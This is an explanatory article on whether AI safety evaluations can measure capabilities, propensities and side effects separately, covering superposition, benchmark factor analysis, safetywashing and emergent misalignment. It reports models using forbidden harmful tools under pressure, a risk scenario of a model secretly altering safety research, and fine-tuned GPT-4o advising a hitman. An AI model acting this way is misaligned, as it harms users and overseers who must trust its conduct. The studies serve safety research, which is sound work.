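# Can the capabilities, side effects and risks of one AI model be evaluated separately?

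## What does it mean to evaluate the effects of one AI computation separately?

AI safety evaluations test AI models for abilities and tendencies that could cause harm. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their models before release, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test some of them. Most tests cover a single subject, such as whether a model can help with computer intrusion or biological weapons, or how readily it deceives people or refuses requests. But all the tests of a model run on the same set of numbers, produced by one training process. Separate results may still describe the model accurately, depending on how its abilities are related and what "separately" means.

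### The training run and the forward pass

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units (neurons) joined by connections of different strengths (weights). A *training run* is the process that sets the weights from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. The first, pretraining, takes weeks or months. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. In post-training, developers fine-tune the network on smaller, chosen datasets and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. "Training run" here covers all of these stages.

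A model's abilities come from training rather than hand-written code. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve a single objective, either lower prediction error or higher reward. An adjustment that improves predictions about chemistry papers also changes weights that the network uses for recipes and detective stories. One training run therefore produces grammar, arithmetic, some knowledge of virology and a conversational style, all in the same weights.

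A *forward pass* is one computation through the network, from input text to a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The network turns the text into lists of numbers, which each layer transforms and passes on. These intermediate numbers, called activations, have to carry all the information that later layers need. A *feature* is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples.

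A layer has thousands of dimensions, while a large model seems to represent millions of features. The leading explanation, which goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. This is *superposition*. Shi and colleagues write the activation vector as a sum,

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d*w*_d,

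where *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* and *w*ᵢ is its direction. A space of *m* dimensions holds only *m* directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up part of another. The network can live with this interference because only a few features are active at any moment.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example of five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, a reading along direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 comes from feature 2.

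Superposition makes it harder to delete one feature without weakening others, but doesn't rule it out. In the same pentagon, suppose an engineer removes feature 1 by erasing everything that lies along its direction. Feature 2, active alone, now reads about 0.90 instead of 1, and a feature two corners away reads about 0.35. The loss is the square of the overlap between the two directions, so an overlap of 0.1 causes a loss of only 1 per cent. Spaces with more dimensions can hold many more features with such small overlaps, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

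Whether two features can be separated also depends on the method used to read them. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, but a simple nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly if they are rarely active.

*Toy Models* directly demonstrates superposition only in small artificial networks, some of which even computed simple functions with overlapping features. The idea that large networks work the same way began as a hypothesis. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things does not prove this hypothesis, because neurons also do this when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons.

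### Capability, propensity, side effect and risk

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic opened to selected customers in April 2026, can supply an example of each of these terms.

A *capability* is what a model can do when it "tries" (a figure of speech) and has a good prompt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Failure on a test is weak evidence of inability, since the prompt may have been poor, the model may have refused, or the tester may have stopped too early. Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious software flaws is a claim about capability. AISI, the UK institute, ran the model on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) with a limit of 100 million tokens, and its performance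 was still rising at that limit. The model failed to complete a range built around industrial equipment, but AISI declined to conclude that it is bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office-computing sections.

A *propensity* is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) consider both what a malicious user could ask of Mythos Preview and what the model will do by itself when it has a difficult goal and some autonomy. A tendency to tamper, without instruction, with the systems it works on would be a propensity.

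The two also behave differently in the mathematics of testing. In a standard model of test performance, the probability of success on a task is σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)). Here *θ* is the system's capability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Offered a sure $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500, a reckless system takes the long shot and a timid one takes the $10, and both miss the option with the highest expected value. So for propensities they multiply two curves, one rising at a lower limit *b*ₗ and the other falling at an upper limit *b*ᵤ:

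*P*(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − *θ*)),

where *θ* now stands for the propensity and *A* scales the peak to 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the capability formula comes back as a special case. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted results better than either did alone.

Measuring a single propensity is harder than writing down its formula. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, and designed each item to measure only one. But they rated each set of items using only that set's scoring guide, so we can't tell from the ratings whether an item for one propensity also measures related ones.

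A *side effect* is a change in capability or propensity that a training step or intervention was not meant to cause. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks and that the model's hacking skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If that account is right, the skill is a side effect because the training aimed at something else, even though a developer might well foresee it.

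*Risk* is the prospect of harm from a model in use, and it depends on capability, propensity and circumstances together. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a case in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to manipulate the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The model would need the skill to do this unnoticed, an inclination to do it, and the access. Mythos Preview already has some of this access because Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding.

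Models with similar capabilities can have very different propensities. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four models a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, then rewrote the questions as realistic harmful requests. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both scored 70 to 75 per cent on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the harmful requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. An evaluator with only the knowledge scores would have rated the two models equally dangerous. The study was a proof of concept, and Bowen and colleagues called its thresholds arbitrary.

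### Three senses of "separately"

*Statistical separability* means that a test score provides information that the other scores do not. Researchers can look for it in a table of scores for many models and use it to decide which tests to run. If two tests always rank models in the same order, a laboratory can skip one of them. When a single statistical dimension accounts for much of the variation in models' benchmark scores, researchers call it a *general capability factor*.

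Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, scored twelve commercial models on their hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, their resistance to repeated attempts to extract it, and how usable their harmful answers were. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores measure different things. They wisely don't claim that the scores are independent, because with twelve models even 0.56 falls just below the usual threshold for distinguishing a correlation from zero.

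*Causal separability* means that one can attribute an effect to a particular mechanism in the model or a particular part of its training. Investigators need it when something has gone wrong and they want to find the cause, such as a dataset or a group of neurons. The usual tool is *ablation*, which means switching off part of the model, or leaving out part of its training data, to see what changes. Finding a feature in the activations doesn't show that it affects behaviour, because, as Shi and colleagues stress, a network may represent a property without using it. To support a causal claim, one must intervene on the feature and measure a change in behaviour.

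*Separability under intervention* means being able to change one capability or propensity without changing the others. This is the sense that matters to a developer deciding what to change, such as one who wants to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous virology but keep its knowledge of medicine. *Entangled capabilities* share mechanisms or training causes, so changing one changes the other. A change in propensities can also spread beyond its target, as in *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning on a narrow task produces misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts.

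Because researchers use ablation both to find causes and to edit models, the two purposes are easy to confuse. An investigator can identify a cause by checking whether the effect disappears, but to show that an edit has no side effects, she must also check everything else the model does.

### Separate modules and a shared part

Two invented cases with small numbers show how far the senses can come apart.

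Two abilities can be strongly correlated across models even if an intervention can remove one without affecting the other. Suppose five models score (20, 22), (35, 33), (50, 52), (65, 63) and (80, 81) on abilities A and B. Both abilities grow with the training budget, and their correlation is 0.996. An evaluator could skip test B and use A's score as the estimate, which would be off by at most two points for these five models. But if A and B are in separate modules in every model, deleting A's module from the middle model changes its scores from (50, 52) to (0, 52).

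After the deletion, an evaluator who still estimated B from A would put it at zero, when it is 52. The correlation between A and B holds for models made in the usual way, and the edited model was not made that way. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained networks that allow this kind of deletion, with a shared core and a small removable module for each of several domains, including virology and cybersecurity.

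For the opposite case, let each ability be the sum of two internal components: A = *u*₁ + *u*₂ and B = *u*₂ + *u*₃. The shared component *u*₂ is 10 in every model.

| Model | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | A | B | A without *u*₂ | B without *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Deleting *u*₂ lowers the scores for both A and B by 10 points in every model, even though the correlation between A and B is −1. Someone who saw only the scores would think the two abilities trade off against each other, and might expect B to rise if a developer weakened A.

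The scores mislead because components that never vary contribute nothing to covariance. The covariance of A and B is Var(*u*₂) + Cov(*u*₁, *u*₂) + Cov(*u*₂, *u*₃) + Cov(*u*₁, *u*₃). Since *u*₂ never varies, the first three terms are zero. This leaves Cov(*u*₁, *u*₃), which involves only the components that A and B do *not* share. Anything that all models have in common drops out of the correlations in the same way, and real models have a lot in common. Bengio and colleagues note that most of the leading ones use the same basic architecture, the transformer.

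A correlation of −1 still lets an evaluator predict one score from the other, so one of the two tests is redundant here. If there are instead four models with (*u*₁, *u*₃) equal to (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10), and *u*₂ stays at 10, the correlation is exactly zero. Each score then provides information that the other doesn't, so both tests are worth running, but deleting *u*₂ still lowers both abilities by 10 points.

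Even when we know the source of every point, as in the table, we may not be able to change one ability without changing the other. In model Z, an engineer can delete *u*₁ to take 10 points off A without lowering B. In model X, *u*₁ is zero and all of A comes from the shared component, so no deletion lowers A alone. Whether two abilities are even partly separable therefore depends on the model.

### One set of weights, several risk reports

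Developers and institutes report each domain of risk separately. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every signatory must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can forgo independent outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is no more dangerous in that respect than one that has already passed. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview puts chemical and biological evaluations in one section and autonomy evaluations in another, and the *Alignment Risk Update* is a separate document.

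The headings overlap, and the Code allows for this. It defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to the risk "alone or in combination with other factors", and it lists deception under both loss of control and harmful manipulation. Hacking skill is just as hard to place under one heading. Most of the attention to Mythos Preview went to how criminals might use it, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that policymakers should treat the same skill as a loss-of-control issue.

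Suppose a company retrains a model to refuse more hacking requests, and its results on cyber tests improve. The biology results in last month's report came from the model before retraining. The company can still rely on them if the two domains are separable under intervention; otherwise it has to run the biology tests again. It can't tell from correlations between past models' scores whether the domains are separable in this sense or entangled.

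## Do different tests measure different things, or one general ability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers usually announce a model with a long table of benchmark results. Google's table for Gemini 3 had the model in first place on nineteen benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, starts from this table in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, because one model would hardly ever come first on nineteen tests of unrelated abilities. A safety evaluator could drop most of the tests if they all measure one thing, but if they don't, an overall ranking leaves out differences between models that may matter for risk.

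### Finding the dimensions in a table of scores

Principal component analysis is a way to find a few weighted sums of the test scores that capture most of the differences between models. Suppose five models have the following scores in maths, in agent tasks (where a model works through many steps with software tools) and in science.

| Model | Maths | Agent tasks | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25 | 35 | 30 |
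| Q | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| R | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| S | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| T | 75 | 65 | 70 |

The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale. She subtracts the test's average (50 for all three) from each score and divides the result by the test's standard deviation (15.8 for maths and agent tasks, 14.1 for science). Each test now has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Then she calculates the correlations, which are 0.60 between maths and agent tasks and 0.89 between science and each of the other two.

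A computer finds the weighted sum with the largest possible variance, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. (In matrix terms, the weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the variance is its eigenvalue.) This sum is 0.55 × maths + 0.55 × agent tasks + 0.62 × science, and its variance is 2.6. It is called the first component, and it accounts for 2.6 of the total variance of 3, or 87 per cent. All its weights are positive, so a model that does well on all three tests scores high on it.

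The second component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first. Here it is 0.71 × agent tasks − 0.71 × maths, and it accounts for the remaining 13 per cent of the variance. Model S scores highest on it because S is better at agent tasks and worse at maths than expected from its general level.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. In the simplest version, a model's standardised score on test *j* is

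*z*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g* + *e*ⱼ,

where *g* is a factor common to all the tests, the loading *λ*ⱼ is the weight of that factor in test *j*, and *e*ⱼ is whatever belongs to that test alone, including noise. If these leftover parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor accounts for the square of the loading in each test, which comes to 65 per cent of the variance on average. Principal component analysis of the same three correlations would put 76 per cent in the first component, because it maximises total variance and so takes in some of what belongs to single tests. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

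For several factors, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, write the whole correlation matrix as

*R* = *ΛΛ*ᵀ + *Ψ*.

*Λ* has one row of loadings per test, and *Ψ* is a diagonal matrix of the variances unique to each test. The software searches for the *Λ* and *Ψ* that most closely reproduce the observed correlations.

Both methods also produce dimensions even when run on random numbers. A common safeguard is *parallel analysis*, in which the analyst runs the same procedure on random tables of the same shape and keeps only the dimensions from the real data that are larger than their random counterparts.

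### The general dimension in real scores

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The median over all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (The chart's notes give these last two figures the other way round, but the summary describes agreement as nearly as high across categories as within them, which fits only this order.) So a maths test predicts how models rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts how they rank on another maths test.

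This agreement is the rationale for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. The benchmarks' median correlation with the index is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. These correlations are inflated because each benchmark is itself part of the index.

In Epoch AI's principal component analysis of the data behind the index, the first component explained about half the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The second component was only slightly larger than that of random data, and the rest looked like noise.

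That second component has positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

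Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with values from the five most similar cases. This probably makes the table look a little more orderly than it would if every score had been measured.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger general factor in a larger sample of models. It used factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, which means the factor explained more than half the variance in each benchmark's scores. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's figure of one half, because ten popular benchmarks are probably more alike than a collection that includes video and computer use.

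A new test might not correlate with this factor. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one component, a set of picture puzzles in which the model completes a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. This is at most a hint, because the study tested only ten models and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7.

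### One deep ability, or many improved together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each needs completely separate work. Developers work on all of them because customers want them all, so the scores still rise together.

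At some times AI abilities have looked separate, and at others they have looked like one general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next token of barely curated web text, but outperformed specialised systems on one language task after another.

Test scores can't show whether models have one general ability or several separate ones that happen to improve together, because in either case newer and more expensive models would do better on all the tests. The invented abilities in separate modules were a small example of the second case, since only the training budget connected them.

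Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data and practice environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since it would be wasteful if improvement in one field carried over freely to the rest. But this is also ambiguous, because training material bought for one industry might turn out to help in ten others.

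One could test for a deep ability by finding an unusual task that no developer has trained for and checking whether models' scores on it follow the general dimension. Epoch AI likes this idea but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which skews the sample of "unusual" tests.

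The two worlds have different implications for safety. In the deep world, a lab that trains a model on mathematics should expect the model to get better at hacking too, while in the contingent world it should expect this only if the training included something close to hacking. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly gained hacking skill from other training. This fits either world, because that training included coding, which is closely related to hacking.

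### Release dates, model size and the choice of axes

The strength of the general dimension depends on which models are in the table. Suppose four old models have the scores (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20) and (40, 40) on two tests, and four new ones have (60, 60), (60, 80), (80, 60) and (80, 80). The correlation between the tests is zero within each generation but 0.80 across all eight models, which is higher than Epoch AI's median for real benchmarks.

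Epoch AI raises this problem itself. Its data on METR's time horizons, a measure of how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. The data for Fiction.liveBench start only in December 2024, so its rankings could much more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models.

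*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis, analysed a large sample of models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. To adjust for model size, Kearns then predicted each score from the number of weights in the model and correlated what was left over. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the agreement between the sets, but much of it remains.

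Kearns also fitted several factor models. An ordinary analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance, which Kearns interprets as largely a stand-in for the AI models' size. A new factor model, with a term for size and an S-shaped curve between ability and score, produced two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent. The curve seems to explain this change, because a version with the curve but no term for size split the variance almost identically, into 41 and 37 per cent. Kearns, however, presents the separation of size from ability as the main advance.

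The curve matters because scores are squeezed near the top of the scale. On the transformed scale, an improvement from 50 to 73 per cent is as large as one from 88 to 95 per cent. Treating all percentage points as equal understates the differences between strong models, which can change how many large factors the analysis finds.

The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, with names such as "Domain QA" and "Social / Ethical Judgment". They used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, instead of parallel analysis, and also required the factors to cover 85 per cent of the variance. In a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue would typically be above 3, so an eigenvalue above 1 does not prove that a factor is a real skill. Still, the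 eight factors were fairly stable. When the researchers left out a random 30 per cent of the models, the resulting factors were less than 14 degrees from the originals. With six or seven factors instead of eight, some skills merged or disappeared.

"One general ability" and "several skills" can be two descriptions of the same scores, because factor analysis does not fix the direction of the axes. Suppose tests A and B have loadings of 0.7 on a general factor and 0.5 on a second factor, while C and D have loadings of 0.7 and −0.5. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.85 and 0.14 for A and B, and to 0.14 and 0.85 for C and D. The correlations stay the same, at 0.74 within each pair and 0.24 between pairs. The original axes describe a general ability plus a contrast like Claudiness, while the turned axes describe two nearly separate skills. An analyst may find one version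 easier to interpret, but both fit the scores equally well.

The choice of axes doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to save effort. Even with eight factors, the tasks overlap so much that Maimon and colleagues could run held-out models on just 12 well-chosen tasks and reconstruct their results on the full set with a low average error.

### Safety tests that follow capability

If so many capability benchmarks overlap, safety benchmarks may overlap with them too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for a wide range of tests. The title means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

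They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and on the safety benchmarks. They then ran a principal component analysis on the capability benchmarks alone and used each model's position on the first component, which explained about 71 per cent of the variance, as its capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. All the safety benchmarks were scored so that higher means safer, so a positive correlation means that more capable models tend to score as safer.

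| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Social bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −0.37 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
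| Questions used in oversight research | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Calibration of confidence | Brier score | 0.96 |
| | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Misleading or altered text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusal) | Human-written | −0.31 |
| | TAP (written by another model) | −0.43 |
| | GCG (computed strings of tokens) | −0.28 |
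| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Biology | −0.88 |
| | Chemistry | −0.81 |
| | Cyber | −0.86 |

(For calibration, the comparison is with accuracy on a general knowledge test.)

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS also count as capability tests. GPQA can be classed as either a safety or a capability benchmark, because some researchers use it for work on supervising advanced AI and its Diamond subset has the highest weight in Epoch AI's general component. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks overlap with capability tests in this way.

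The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time gets a worse score of 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. RMS calibration error uses only the first term, and its correlation with accuracy is just 0.20.

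Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of hazardous knowledge are not prone to safetywashing, and they are right, since making a model more capable doesn't make it look safer on these tests. But general capability and safety scores on these tests have a strong negative correlation, so an evaluator who knew the general capability of one of these models could already make a good guess at its hazardous knowledge. The same is true, less strongly, of sycophancy. Its correlation with general capability is −0.67, which is about as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, though Ren and colleagues describe it as low.

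Moral knowledge rises with capability, while conduct in text games and resistance to flattery get worse. This looks like the distinction between capability and propensity, which Ren and colleagues also suggest, but they warn against assuming it applies to a new test without measuring. A test's label is a poor guide to whether its scores rise with capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests are all classed as tests of adversarial robustness, but ANLI has a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the jailbreak tests have negative correlations.

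The numbers come from models of 2023 and 2024, ranging in size from a Qwen model with half a billion weights to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B. Such a wide range of sizes inflates correlations, as does a wide range of release dates. With 26 models, a correlation between −0.39 and 0.39 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and all three results on social bias fall within that range.

The format of a test can also affect whether it appears to measure something the other tests don't. *Safetywashing* used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In a later study, Maimon and colleagues also had models write their own answers to its questions, and they classed TruthfulQA among the tasks that add information to the rest.

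### Capability and propensity

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure propensity separately from capability. It placed twelve models in simulated jobs, each with a task and two tools for completing it. One tool was safe but always returned an error. The other was harmful, and the instructions forbade its use and described the damage it would do. Up to twelve messages from increasingly senior staff then raised the pressure, for example with a closer deadline or a larger financial loss. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the harmful tool at any point. Skill should have little effect on the score, because the harmful tool needs no input beyond the decision to use it.

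Scores under pressure ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, was about 0.10, and Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. But with twelve models, a correlation of 0.10 has a confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.64, which rules out a very strong link between capability and propensity but not a moderate one. The direction of the correlation is also unclear, because the chart's caption relates the ratings to propensity while the main text relates them to safety, which is the opposite. This makes little difference when the interval is so wide.

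LMArena is also a debatable standard for comparison. *Safetywashing* treated it, under its earlier name Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment, and found that it correlated with the capability score at only 0.62.

Propensities may have a general dimension of their own. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, models that used harmful tools more often in biology scenarios usually did so in cyber scenarios too. The published scores for the two domains correlate at 0.92 across eleven of the twelve models. Sehwag and colleagues stress that weaknesses are specific to a domain, and most models did use harmful tools more often in cyber scenarios than in biology ones. In every scenario, the safe tool is broken and the messages put increasing pressure on the model, so part of the correlation may reflect how models react to that situation in particular.

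Details of the test's design can change the scores. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left their function and the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent.

### Two safety tests with capability held fixed

Suppose an honesty test and a jailbreak test correlate at 0.60 across models. They may have something in common that is specific to safety, or they may both simply follow capability, with which they correlate at 0.80 and 0.70. A *partial correlation* removes from each test the part that capability predicts, and then correlates the remainders. With A for honesty, B for jailbreaks and C for capability, it is

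*r*(AB | C) = (*r*_AB − *r*_AC · *r*_BC) / √((1 − *r*_AC²)(1 − *r*_BC²))

= (0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09.

If the two tests shared only capability, their correlation would be 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, the product of their loadings, as in factor analysis. The observed correlation is 0.60, so capability can account for nearly all of the agreement.

An evaluator who already knows a model's capability still has reason to run both the honesty test and the jailbreak test. Capability leaves 36 per cent of the variance in honesty scores and 51 per cent of the variance in jailbreak scores unexplained. The correlation between these unexplained parts is only 0.09, which means that each accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance in the other, so each test adds new information.

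The partial correlation of 0.09 is uncertain. With 26 models, as in *Safetywashing*, its confidence interval would run from about −0.31 to 0.47. If a tenth of the variance in the capability score is noise, the true correlations with capability are 0.84 and 0.74 instead of 0.80 and 0.70, and the partial correlation becomes −0.06.

Holding capability fixed can also create a correlation that wasn't there. Suppose two safety tests are uncorrelated, but both are included in the capability index and correlate with it at 0.5. Their partial correlation is then (0 − 0.25)/0.75, or −0.33. Someone who saw only this figure might report a trade-off between two kinds of safety, even though the negative correlation comes entirely from how the index was built.

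Even if the value were exactly zero, the causes would still be unknown. Capability might directly raise both scores, perhaps because both tests reward careful reading. Or richer developers might buy both more computing power and more safety training, in which case capability raises neither score. Both results might also depend on one mechanism that improves as capability increases, such as one that infers what a user really wants. Holding capability fixed would then remove the mechanism's contribution from the statistics, but damaging the mechanism would still lower both safety scores.

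## What else changes when a model is trained on a narrow task?

Correlations between models' scores don't show what causes them, but experiments on a single model can identify some of the causes. Researchers train the model on one more task and then test unrelated behaviours. If those behaviours change, but stay the same in a copy trained on harmless examples of the same kind, the content of the examples caused the change. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to behave badly on a narrow task also behaves badly on unrelated prompts.

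### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every training answer was code with a security flaw and no warning about it, and none of the requests mentioned security. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

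The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests, which the original GPT-4o rarely did. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge scored coherence so that the researchers could discard gibberish. About 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The fine-tuned model advised a bored user to look for expired medicines that would make them woozy, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 showed much less of the effect.

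Comparison models help narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters as well as their content.

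The remaining comparison was with "jailbroken" models, which researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but didn't give harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models usually refused openly harmful requests but could give harmful answers to innocent questions, so a test of refusals alone would have missed most of their harmful behavior.

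Betley and colleagues examined whether a developer could stop training before the side effect appears. They trained one copy of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on secure code and another on insecure code, and tested both every ten steps. After about 40 steps, the copies began to differ in how likely they were to choose misaligned answers. The security of their code already differed by then, but the insecure copy kept getting better at its task, writing insecure code, for the rest of the training. Stopping at step 40 would avoid much of the misalignment, but the model would be worse at its task than if it had finished training.

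Other narrow datasets have similar effects. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and left the instructions out of the training data. Many of the sequences contained numbers like 666 and 911. Such numbers are not essential to the effect, since *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment that filtered them out and still produced misalignment.

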